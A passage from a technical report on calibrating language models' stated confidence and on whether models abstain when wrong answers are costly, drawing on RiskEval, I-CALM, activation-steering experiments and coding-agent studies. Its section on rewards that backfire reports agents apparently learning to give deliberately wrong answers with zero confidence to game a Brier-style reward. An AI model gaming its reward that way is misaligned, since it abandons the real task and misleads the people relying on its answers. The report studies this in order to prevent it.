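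Some penalties that favour honest confidence lack this second property. With the cross-entropy penalty that VOCAL uses, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get 0. Training could therefore teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

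Damani and colleagues used this reward in a method they call RLCR. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
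|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, which is what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself, since just telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

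The ECE on unfamiliar questions is still large, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. An agent's work is often unfamiliar, so the second ECE column is the better guide to the calibration a developer should expect.

The Brier penalty is also weak where it matters most for an agent. A model that states 95% when the truth is 85% loses only 0.01 of its reward on average, so training does little to correct the mistake. But for an agent deleting folders with $190 at stake, the same mistake costs $20 per deletion.

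### When the reward backfires

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to small agents that search for information before answering. Calibration improved, but accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Model | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: Brier | Accuracy: separated | ECE: ordinary | ECE: Brier | ECE: separated |
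|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43% | 22% | 46% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 65% | 69% | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46% | 29% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The smallest agent got only half as many answers right as it had with ordinary training, although its ECE of 0.09 looks excellent and its AUROC was 0.94. Xuan and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to fail safely by giving wrong answers with no confidence.

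This is compatible with the proof that the Brier reward favours the best answer, because the proof describes a model that already states its confidence honestly. Models begin training overconfident. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being right and states 90%. Its expected reward is 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so the first improvement it finds may be to give up. Even an honest agent gains little from trying a hard question, since a 20% chance of being right earns an expected reward of only 0.04.

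The "separated" columns show the researchers' solution, a reward that keeps right answers well above wrong ones:

- a right answer earns 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- a wrong answer earns −*β*₂*q*²

A correct answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. Accuracy recovered, and expected calibration error (ECE) stayed well below its level after ordinary training. The improvement carried over to harder mathematics problems with a code interpreter, but ECE there stayed above 0.5.

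This reward has a catch of its own. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the confidence that earns the most:

*q* = *β*₁*p* / (*β*₁*p* + *β*₂(1 − *p*))

This equals *p* only when *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the same. If *β*₁ is twice *β*₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67% confidence. Xuan and colleagues require only that both constants be positive, so a developer who tunes them separately to improve accuracy could inadvertently train the agent to exaggerate its confidence.

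### Training on what readers conclude

These rewards apply to stated numbers, but a person may still misread the words that express them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed this earlier by adding simulated readers to the training. A model wrote a passage, the simulated readers used it to forecast the answers to related questions, and the model's reward depended on how good those forecasts were. In principle, this corrects both overconfidence and wording that readers misunderstand. However, it depends on how closely the simulated readers match real ones, and language models don't interpret hedges quite as people do.

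### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and use them in training. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This is close to what Liu, Yona and colleagues call faithfulness, but the constitution also calls for the model's confidence to be calibrated to the evidence.

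The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking gives a model reason to hedge and to abstain, unlike tests that score a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally.

An agent can't use a ranking to decide when to abstain, however, because a ranking doesn't set an action threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer could be equal to the reward for a right one, or 19 times as large, and both penalties would fit OpenAI's ranking.

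## Do models act on the confidence they state?

A developer can supply the threshold that OpenAI's ranking lacks by telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. That penalty and its own confidence are all the model needs to decide whether to answer or abstain. Researchers have tested whether models decide this way, and the results seem to conflict. In one test, models kept answering despite enormous penalties. In other experiments, changing a model's internal confidence changed how often it abstained, and a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would answer or abstain than of whether it was right.

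### Answering at almost any price

RiskEval, a test that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The prompt states the penalty *λ*, which ranges from 0.1 to 100. The action threshold, *λ*/(1 + *λ*), is therefore about 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. For the server's owner, who would lose $190 or gain $10, the equivalent penalty is 19.

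The researchers tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, which is appropriate because the penalty is not evidence about the answer. But the models kept answering almost every question, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain.

Wang and colleagues use two measures of how well a model acts on its confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model did what the threshold rule prescribes for its stated confidence. Regret is 0 when the model followed the rule, and otherwise it is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. If the penalty is 10, the threshold is 0.91, so a model that answers with 60% confidence has a regret of 0.91 − 0.60 = 0.31.

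They also divide the points by 1 + *λ*, so that they can average results across penalties. For any one penalty, this gives:

score = share of questions answered × (accuracy of those answers − threshold)

A model that always abstains scores 0. The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column shows the results when a program applies the threshold rule to the model's stated confidence, regardless of whether the model chose to answer or abstain.

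| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Regret | Score: model decides | Score: rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.08 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | 62% | 0.12 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | 26% | 0.16 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | 19% | 0.37 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 0.84 | 15% | 0.06 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
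| Qwen3 Next, reasoning | 94% | 0.82 | 49% | 0.03 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule helped all ten models on this test, so their stated confidence contained information they had not used. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often express their uncertainty accurately but don't act on it.

That is only part of the problem, because every score in the last column is still below 0. By the formula above, a negative score means that the answers the rule let through, in which the models had claimed at least 91% confidence, were right less often than the threshold required. ECE on this test ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so "accurately" does not describe how the models stated their confidence here.

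We can roughly separate the loss due to overconfidence from the loss due to not acting on stated confidence. GPT-5 mini lost 0.537 compared with always abstaining. The rule recovered 0.450 of that, and the remaining 0.087 came from overconfidence. For the Qwen model, the rule recovered 0.421 of 0.790, so overconfidence accounts for almost half of the loss. On GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5 mini had an ECE of only 0.09, the rule raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007, so nearly all of the loss there came from not acting on its stated confidence.

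Regret and policy consistency don't measure overconfidence, because both are calculated as if the stated confidence were correct. A model that states 100% every time and answers everything has perfect consistency and no regret, even if all its answers are wrong. That explains why the Qwen model has the lowest regret in the table but one of the worst scores. GPT-5 nano has the highest regret largely because it stated lower confidence.

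The rule can also hurt underconfident models. On GSM8K, GPT-5 nano stated 81% confidence on average, but about 97% of its answers were correct. The rule made it withhold many answers worth giving, and its score fell slightly.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, seems to show the opposite. It used SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options, and had four phases:

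1. The model answers 1,000 questions and can't abstain. The researchers record its token confidence and separately ask for a confidence label.
2. The model sees the same questions again, with abstaining as a fifth option.
3. The researchers raise or lower a confidence signal inside the model and measure how often it abstains.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain when its confidence is below a given percentage.

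Measuring confidence before the model can abstain matters, because otherwise a decision to abstain could itself lower the measured confidence.

When abstaining was allowed, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, Qwen 80B on 44%, DeepSeek's 671B model on 82% and Gemma 3 27B on 27%. Kumaran and colleagues described these choices with a logistic curve. Leaving out a smaller term for the difficulty of the question, it is:

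P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((*c* − *T*) / *s*))

Here *c* is the token confidence from the first phase, after temperature scaling. *T* is the implicit threshold, where the model abstains half the time, and *s* shows how gradual the change is. *T* was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma, and *s* was about 18 percentage points for both. (GPT-4o's threshold is less clear. The paper puts it at 77%, but its fit with confidence alone implies 56%.)

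With *s* at 18 points, the model follows the threshold only loosely. It still answers 27% of the time when its confidence is 18 points below the threshold. An agent that followed the same curve would delete more than a quarter of the folders for which its confidence was that far below the threshold.

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. But for GPT-4o, confidence alone scored only 0.11 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect prediction, so most of the variation had other causes.

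The abstentions were also not very selective. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o got 637 right and 363 wrong when it had to answer, and 300 right and 134 wrong when it could abstain. The option to abstain removed 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. Allowing abstention is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Changing the confidence inside the model

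The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it. Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. To get the pattern, they took the average activations on 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average on 25 questions where that preference was weak. On 500 new questions, adding this pattern pushed the model towards confidence and subtracting it pushed the model towards doubt.

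Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards doubt and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards confidence. In a further analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model used its confidence accounted for 26%.

This shows that the pattern controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to the abstain option, so the pattern could simply encode a tendency to abstain. The 67% figure has a similar weakness because it measures confidence by how much probability moves between the answers and the abstain option, which is nearly the same as the decision whether to abstain.

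In June 2026, Kumaran ran a cleaner test on Gemma 4 31B, using a pattern based on confidence labels the model gave before abstaining was mentioned. Pushing the model towards low confidence made it abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the part of the pattern that overlapped with token confidence. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

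### Following an instructed threshold

In the last phase, the prompt instructed the model to rate its confidence privately and to answer only if that confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Otherwise, the model was to abstain by asking for advice from an "oracle", an imaginary model that always has the right answer. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and at each threshold, whether they abstained still depended on their confidence.

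The models did not follow the instruction precisely. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve for each model, and these curves imply the following behaviour for an answer with a token confidence of 80%:

| Model | Told to answer above 60%, but abstains | Told to answer above 95%, but answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% of the time | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 40% | 38% |

Some of these apparent mistakes may occur because token confidence differs from the model's private rating. But the server's owner can't see the private rating either, so they have the same problem. If an agent behaved like DeepSeek's model and its system prompt was "delete only if you are more than 95% sure", it would still carry out more than a third of the deletions whose confidence was 80%.

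The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their results therefore describe models that abstain, under prompts that get them to abstain. Llama, and Gemma with the original prompt, behaved much more like the models in RiskEval.

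### Truth or commitment?

Token confidence was the main measure in those experiments, but labels such as "highly likely" also helped predict abstention in all four models. This is surprising because the labels were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran followed up on this in the June study, where a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

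The study measures how well confidence predicts each outcome and takes the difference, called the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision to abstain − AUROC for correctness

A gap of 0 means confidence predicts the model's decision and its correctness equally well. Four models that answered without reasoning had a median gap of +0.13 for confidence labels, +0.20 for percentages and +0.02 for token confidence. Four reasoning models had a median gap of +0.16 for labels. The gap for stated confidence remained when Kumaran removed the prompt's warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

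Kumaran interprets stated confidence as mainly a sign of how ready the model is to commit to its answer. So if an agent says it is 95% confident that a folder is unused, that figure may be a better guide to whether the agent will delete the folder than to whether it should.

However, a well-calibrated model that follows the right rule for abstaining can also have a positive gap. For example, the sorting signal from the start of this report has two confidence levels, 90% and 30%, and an AUROC of 0.81 for correctness. If the model answers only when its confidence is above 50%, its confidence predicts every decision, so the AUROC for abstention is 1 and the gap is +0.19. The gap arises because the decision depends only on confidence, while correctness also depends on information the model lacks.

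Kumaran responds to this objection with a residual analysis. For each model and dataset, a linear regression predicts stated confidence from token confidence. Subtracting the prediction leaves the residual, the part of stated confidence that token confidence doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be pure noise and predict neither outcome.

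The part of the confidence labels that token confidence didn't explain predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. In the reverse analysis, the part of token confidence that the labels didn't explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

This rules out the idea that stated confidence simply contains extra evidence about the answer. It doesn't clearly show a separate readiness to commit, because that conclusion depends on the noise entering only when the model writes down its confidence. If the noise is already in the estimate that the model compares with its threshold, a random error that makes the model too sure will both raise its stated confidence and make it more likely to commit. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness,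 which is what the study found.

The evidence from inside the model is stronger. A simple classifier applied to Gemma 4's activations immediately after it answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66, and the directions in the activations that predicted abstention and correctness were almost perpendicular. Using activations from the end of the question, before the model answered, lowered the AUROC for abstention to 0.68. This suggests that much of the decision forms as the model commits to an answer.

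It makes little difference to the server's owner whether the extra component is a readiness to commit or an error the model acts on. Either way, an agent that acts consistently with its stated confidence may be acting on poor evidence, and a check that compares its confidence with its decision would miss the problem.

### Paying a model to abstain

Abstaining earns nothing in RiskEval, but Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it a positive payoff in *I-CALM*. They also prompted the model to state its confidence and gave it five short principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The payoffs exist only in the prompt, and the method doesn't train the model.

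If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *β* and abstaining earns *γ*, answering is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)*β* ≥ *γ*. The threshold is therefore:

*p* ≥ (*β* + *γ*) / (1 + *β*)

With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.4, the model should answer only if it is at least 70% sure. The table shows what GPT-5 mini did on 14,267 factual questions with *β* = 1 and without the five principles in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

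| Payoff for abstaining | Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of answers | Points per question | Points for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not mentioned) | 0.50 | 85% | 51% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 69% | 58% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 65% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.80 |

When told it would be rewarded for abstaining, GPT-5 mini reduced the share of questions it answered by 16 percentage points. Quadrupling the reward reduced that share by only 4 more points, although it raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 60% to 90%. The model seems to have responded to the existence of a reward without calculating when answering was worthwhile. With any of the rewards for abstaining, it would have earned more by never answering.

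With a payoff of 0.4 for abstaining, the five principles reduced the share of questions the model answered from 69% to 56% and raised its accuracy from 58% to 65%. The model then earned 0.34 points per question, still less than the 0.40 it could have earned by always abstaining.

Results were similar with more extreme payoffs. Zong and colleagues found that with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 mini abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. With a 100-point penalty, it abstained on 47%. Rewarding abstention with 40 points raised this to 78%. Since a right answer earned only 1 point, the model should then have abstained every time, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of all questions.

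The prompt also made abstaining unusually easy. After writing "I don't know", the model still had to give its best guess, so that the researchers could see whether abstaining had prevented an error. A model trained to be helpful may abstain more readily when it can still offer an answer. An agent that declines to delete a folder has no similar option, unless it can recommend the deletion to the folder's owner.

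Zong and colleagues compared their method, I-CALM, with ranking answers by the confidence a model stated under a plainer prompt and keeping the same number from the top. Ranking was better for GPT-5 mini, with 32% of the kept answers wrong compared with 36% for I-CALM. The two methods were almost equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and I-CALM was clearly better for Llama 3 8B, with 52% wrong compared with 57% for ranking. So neither the model's own decision nor its stated confidence is always the better guide to which answers to keep.

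### Can all these results be true?

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different parts of the decision. In the logistic curve, confidence *c* and the threshold *T* are separate. Kumaran and colleagues show that *c* affects what a model does when the instructions stay the same. RiskEval and I-CALM show that *T* barely changes when the size of the payoffs changes. A model could therefore be more willing to answer when it is more confident, and still answer just as often when the penalty for a mistake is 100 times as large.

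*T* did move when the prompt gave the threshold as a percentage. This suggests that models have trouble turning payoffs into a threshold, a calculation that RiskEval leaves to them. But the studies also differed in other ways that could explain the results:

| Experiment | What the prompt says about risk | What happens after abstaining | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskEval | Points for right and wrong answers | 0 points | Answer and confidence in one reply |
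| Four-phase study, free choice | Some questions may have no right answer | Nothing | One token, no reasoning |
| Four-phase study, instructed threshold | Minimum confidence as a percentage | An oracle gives advice | One token, no reasoning |
| June study | Some questions have no right answer | The user sees "I don't know" | Separate decision about an earlier answer |
| I-CALM | Points for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining | The model gives a best guess | Answer and confidence in one reply |

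The four-phase study included a false warning that some questions had no right answer, which gave models a reason to abstain that was unrelated to the stakes. RiskEval's prompt instead encourages answering, because it tells the model to "provide your best answer", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction not to abstain.

Asking a model to state its confidence in the same reply as its answer may also make it more likely to answer. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence rating from the I-CALM prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. One possible reason is that the rating lets a model express doubt by writing "40%" beside an answer instead of abstaining. This would be a problem for an agent, because a low confidence rating does not undo an action such as deleting a folder.

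Differences between the models probably explain less. DeepSeek's V3 model abstained on 82% of questions after a warning, while the later V3.2 answered nearly everything in RiskEval. GPT-5 mini was tested in both RiskEval and I-CALM, and abstained more once the prompt rewarded abstaining. The questions may matter more than the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, models were often sure of wrong answers, so even a model that acted perfectly on its confidence would still have given many of those wrong answers.

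Reasoning could also matter, since the four-phase study did not let models reason before answering. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, which included Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy fell as low as 7%, but no model abstained on more than 46% of any set of questions. So even with a warning, a model that was nearly always wrong gave the user most of its answers. Wang and colleagues found something similar.

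### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the models and questions the same and change only how the prompt expresses a threshold of 95%. For example:

- a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 19 and abstaining earns 0;
- a right answer earns 20 points, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 19;
- the model should answer only if it is at least 95% sure.

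The second version adds 19 to every payoff in the first, which doesn't change which decision is best. A model that weighs its confidence against the stakes would abstain equally often in all three versions. If a model abstained much more when abstaining earned 19 points, it would be responding to the mention of a reward. If it abstained correctly only when it saw "95%", it would be having trouble calculating that threshold from the payoffs, and a developer could fix that by doing the arithmetic for it.

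The researchers would repeat this with thresholds of 50% and 80%, with and without reasoning, and with and without a warning to be careful. They would measure confidence in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the stakes, and compare it with both the model's correctness and its decision. In an open model, they could also steer confidence up and down in each version. If steering changed how often the model abstained in every version, but changing the payoffs never did, the model's decisions would depend on its confidence but not on the stakes.

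The same design could use commands instead of questions, in a disposable copy of a server where the model either deletes a folder or leaves it alone. All of the experiments above used exam or trivia questions, and a model that has learned to guess on tests may be more or less careful when its answer is a command.

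## What happens to confidence over a long task?

To free disk space on a server, an agent has to find the right disk, list its folders, read the access records, look for programs that need the files, make a backup and run the deletion. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and each has a 95% chance of success regardless of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the whole job to have a 95% chance of success, each step would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

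An agent can truthfully call every step "almost certain" while working on a task that will probably fail. However, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the correct chance of overall success only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are, because each one uses the results of earlier ones.

### Why step estimates don't settle the whole

Suppose an agent checks a folder's access records and then searches the configuration files for its name, and each check is right 90% of the time. If every mistake comes from copying the wrong folder name at the start, both checks go wrong together, and both are right 90% of the time. If the two checks never go wrong on the same job, 10% of jobs fail at the first check and another 10% at the second, so both are right only 80% of the time. In general, for steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

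P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two successes. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.09*ρ*, or 81% if the steps are independent. The range of possible values widens quickly as steps are added. Twenty steps at 95% each could all succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time.

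*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, defines calibration separately for single steps and whole runs. Step confidence is calibrated if a share *p* of the steps given confidence *p* succeed. A forecast of whether the whole run will succeed is calibrated if, at each point in the run, a share *r* of the runs given forecast *r* succeed. Without the requirement at each point, forecasts that are 20 points too low at the first step and 20 points too high at the tenth could look perfect on average.

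The survey's first proposition is that multiplying calibrated step confidences doesn't guarantee a calibrated confidence for the whole task. The proof uses a two-step task that depends on a single coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads, 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

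To multiply correctly, one needs *q*ₖ, the chance that step *k* succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. The second proposition gives the gap between *q*ₖ and the step's overall success rate *p*ₖ:

*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ = *ρ*ₖ √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)) √((1 − *R*ₖ₋₁) / *R*ₖ₋₁)

*R*ₖ₋₁ is the chance that all the earlier steps succeeded, and *ρ*ₖ is the correlation between that outcome and success at step *k*. The error from multiplying overall success rates is at most the sum of the sizes of these gaps. For a step with a 95% success rate and a weak correlation of 0.1, the gap is 0.7 points if the earlier steps had a 90% chance of all succeeding, and 2.2 points if they had a 50% chance. The same weak correlation therefore produces a larger gap late in a long task.

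Both propositions assume that a failed step ruins the task. That is true when an agent deletes the wrong folder without a backup, but the agent can correct a mistyped search and continue.

The survey measured these effects in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores where a built-in planner can be used to check whether each action moved the agent further from its goal. For an agent running Qwen3.5 9B, multiplying the true success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get through them without a mistake, but 62% did. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Multiplying accurate step rates gave too low an estimate because successes tended to occur together.

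Multiplying an agent's stated confidence across steps can cause a larger error in the opposite direction. When a model answered chains of four questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions to 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the separate answers shifted the product by 47 points, while the correlation shifted it by only 5. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of 20 independent steps but is right 90% of the time, the product implies a 36% chance of success when the true chance is 12%.

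### Coding agents that expect to succeed

A developer can ask for one estimate of the whole task instead of combining estimates for each step. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. A typical task requires editing about 107 lines across four files, and tests determine whether the result works.

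Three models wrote the patches, and for each, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the run so far when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the steps were complete. Afterwards, it inspected the finished patch. In another version of the final check, it was prompted to look for bugs before estimating.

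| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All of these predictions were far too high, and they barely separated good patches from bad ones. The AUROC of the ordinary final check was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Estimates made before any code existed scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewing model's confidence, whereas without one the model has to assess how hard the task is.

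Agreement between models was not a reliable safeguard either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Looking for bugs sometimes revealed a real problem. One patch added a missing identifier to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer considered the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

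Part of the improvement came from lower estimates on all patches, whether or not they worked. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed, so the prompt lowered its confidence without helping it identify the failures. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. A larger drop on failed patches would be more useful, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

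Rescaling can lower confidence without the second review. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary final estimates, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But rescaling keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. An ECE of 0.01 is suspiciously low for 100 tasks, where chance moves the overall success rate by about 5 points. The correction could produce such a low ECE if it was fitted to the same tasks and gave nearly every patch a probability of about 35%.

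That would be an accurate summary of GPT's record but a poor guide to which patches a person should review. Suppose GPT writes 100 patches, 65 of them faulty, and a person has time to check 50. If the confidence scores follow bell curves with an AUROC of 0.58, checking the 50 patches with the lowest scores would catch about 35 faulty ones, compared with 32 or 33 for 50 patches chosen at random.

Newer models have since replaced all three. A model that solved more of the same tasks would look less overconfident even if its estimates didn't change, because the overconfidence gap is the average prediction minus the success rate. If GPT had solved 73% of the tasks, its average prediction of 73% would have been exactly right, but its AUROC could still have been 0.58.

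### Does confidence fall when a task goes wrong?

Confidence fell during the coding tasks, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 17%, and GPT's went from 67% to 47%. Once the patch was finished, a reviewer running the same model gave higher estimates again, 61% for Claude and 73% for GPT. A program that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped, to prevent damage, would therefore have ended many good runs.

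The survey found the opposite problem. At every step, its agents estimated their chance of completing the task. The tasks came from ALFWorld and from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Task | Model | Tasks completed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
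|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5 9B | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in August 2026, is the newest and most capable of these models. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5 32B but was more overconfident, although its late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

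The two sets of results can both be right because they group the forecasts differently. Every coding run contributed an estimate at the halfway point. In ALFWorld, successful runs often finished early, so most of the runs still going at step 45 eventually failed. An agent that forecast a 60% chance of success at every step would therefore be overconfident by step 45, even though its forecast hadn't changed. Grouping doesn't explain all of the late overconfidence, because Qwen2.5 32B was also overconfident near the end of its HotpotQA runs when the researchers grouped forecasts by the share of the run completed.

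A single ECE for the whole run would hide this drift. For Qwen2.5 32B, the ECE was 0.125, a figure that combines forecasts that were too low early and too high late. A standard correction fitted to all the forecasts together reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. That overconfidence matters because agents often delete files or send messages late in a job, after gathering information.

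In the ALFWorld runs, both models' confidence in single steps was too low on average, even as their forecasts for the whole task became much too high. Yet they were about 85% confident in the action that was their first mistake. The agent later got back to where it had been in roughly 60% of the runs with a mistake, but no more than 10% of all runs with a mistake ended in success. The survey attributes the low success rate to the steps agents used up undoing their mistakes.

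### Search results and code

The tools an agent uses can also change its confidence. Before training agents with the calibration rewards described earlier, Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study with Qwen2.5 3B. They compared the model answering alone, the same model given a tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use that tool. To separate confidence from accuracy, they looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong. The table shows the average confidence in those answers.

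| Tool | Questions | No tool | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search | HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code | MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues explain that search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while code returns a definite result or an error message. On a server, reading an old wiki page about a folder would be like searching, and checking whether any program has the folder's files open would be like running code.

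The explanation is plausible, but this test can't establish it. The search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the kind of question changed along with the tool. The model also began with 97% confidence in its wrong mathematical answers, so its confidence had little room to rise. The lowest figure with code, 87%, is still far too high for answers that are all wrong. The test used one small model, and a larger one might give less weight to search results.

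### Giving an agent its own doubts

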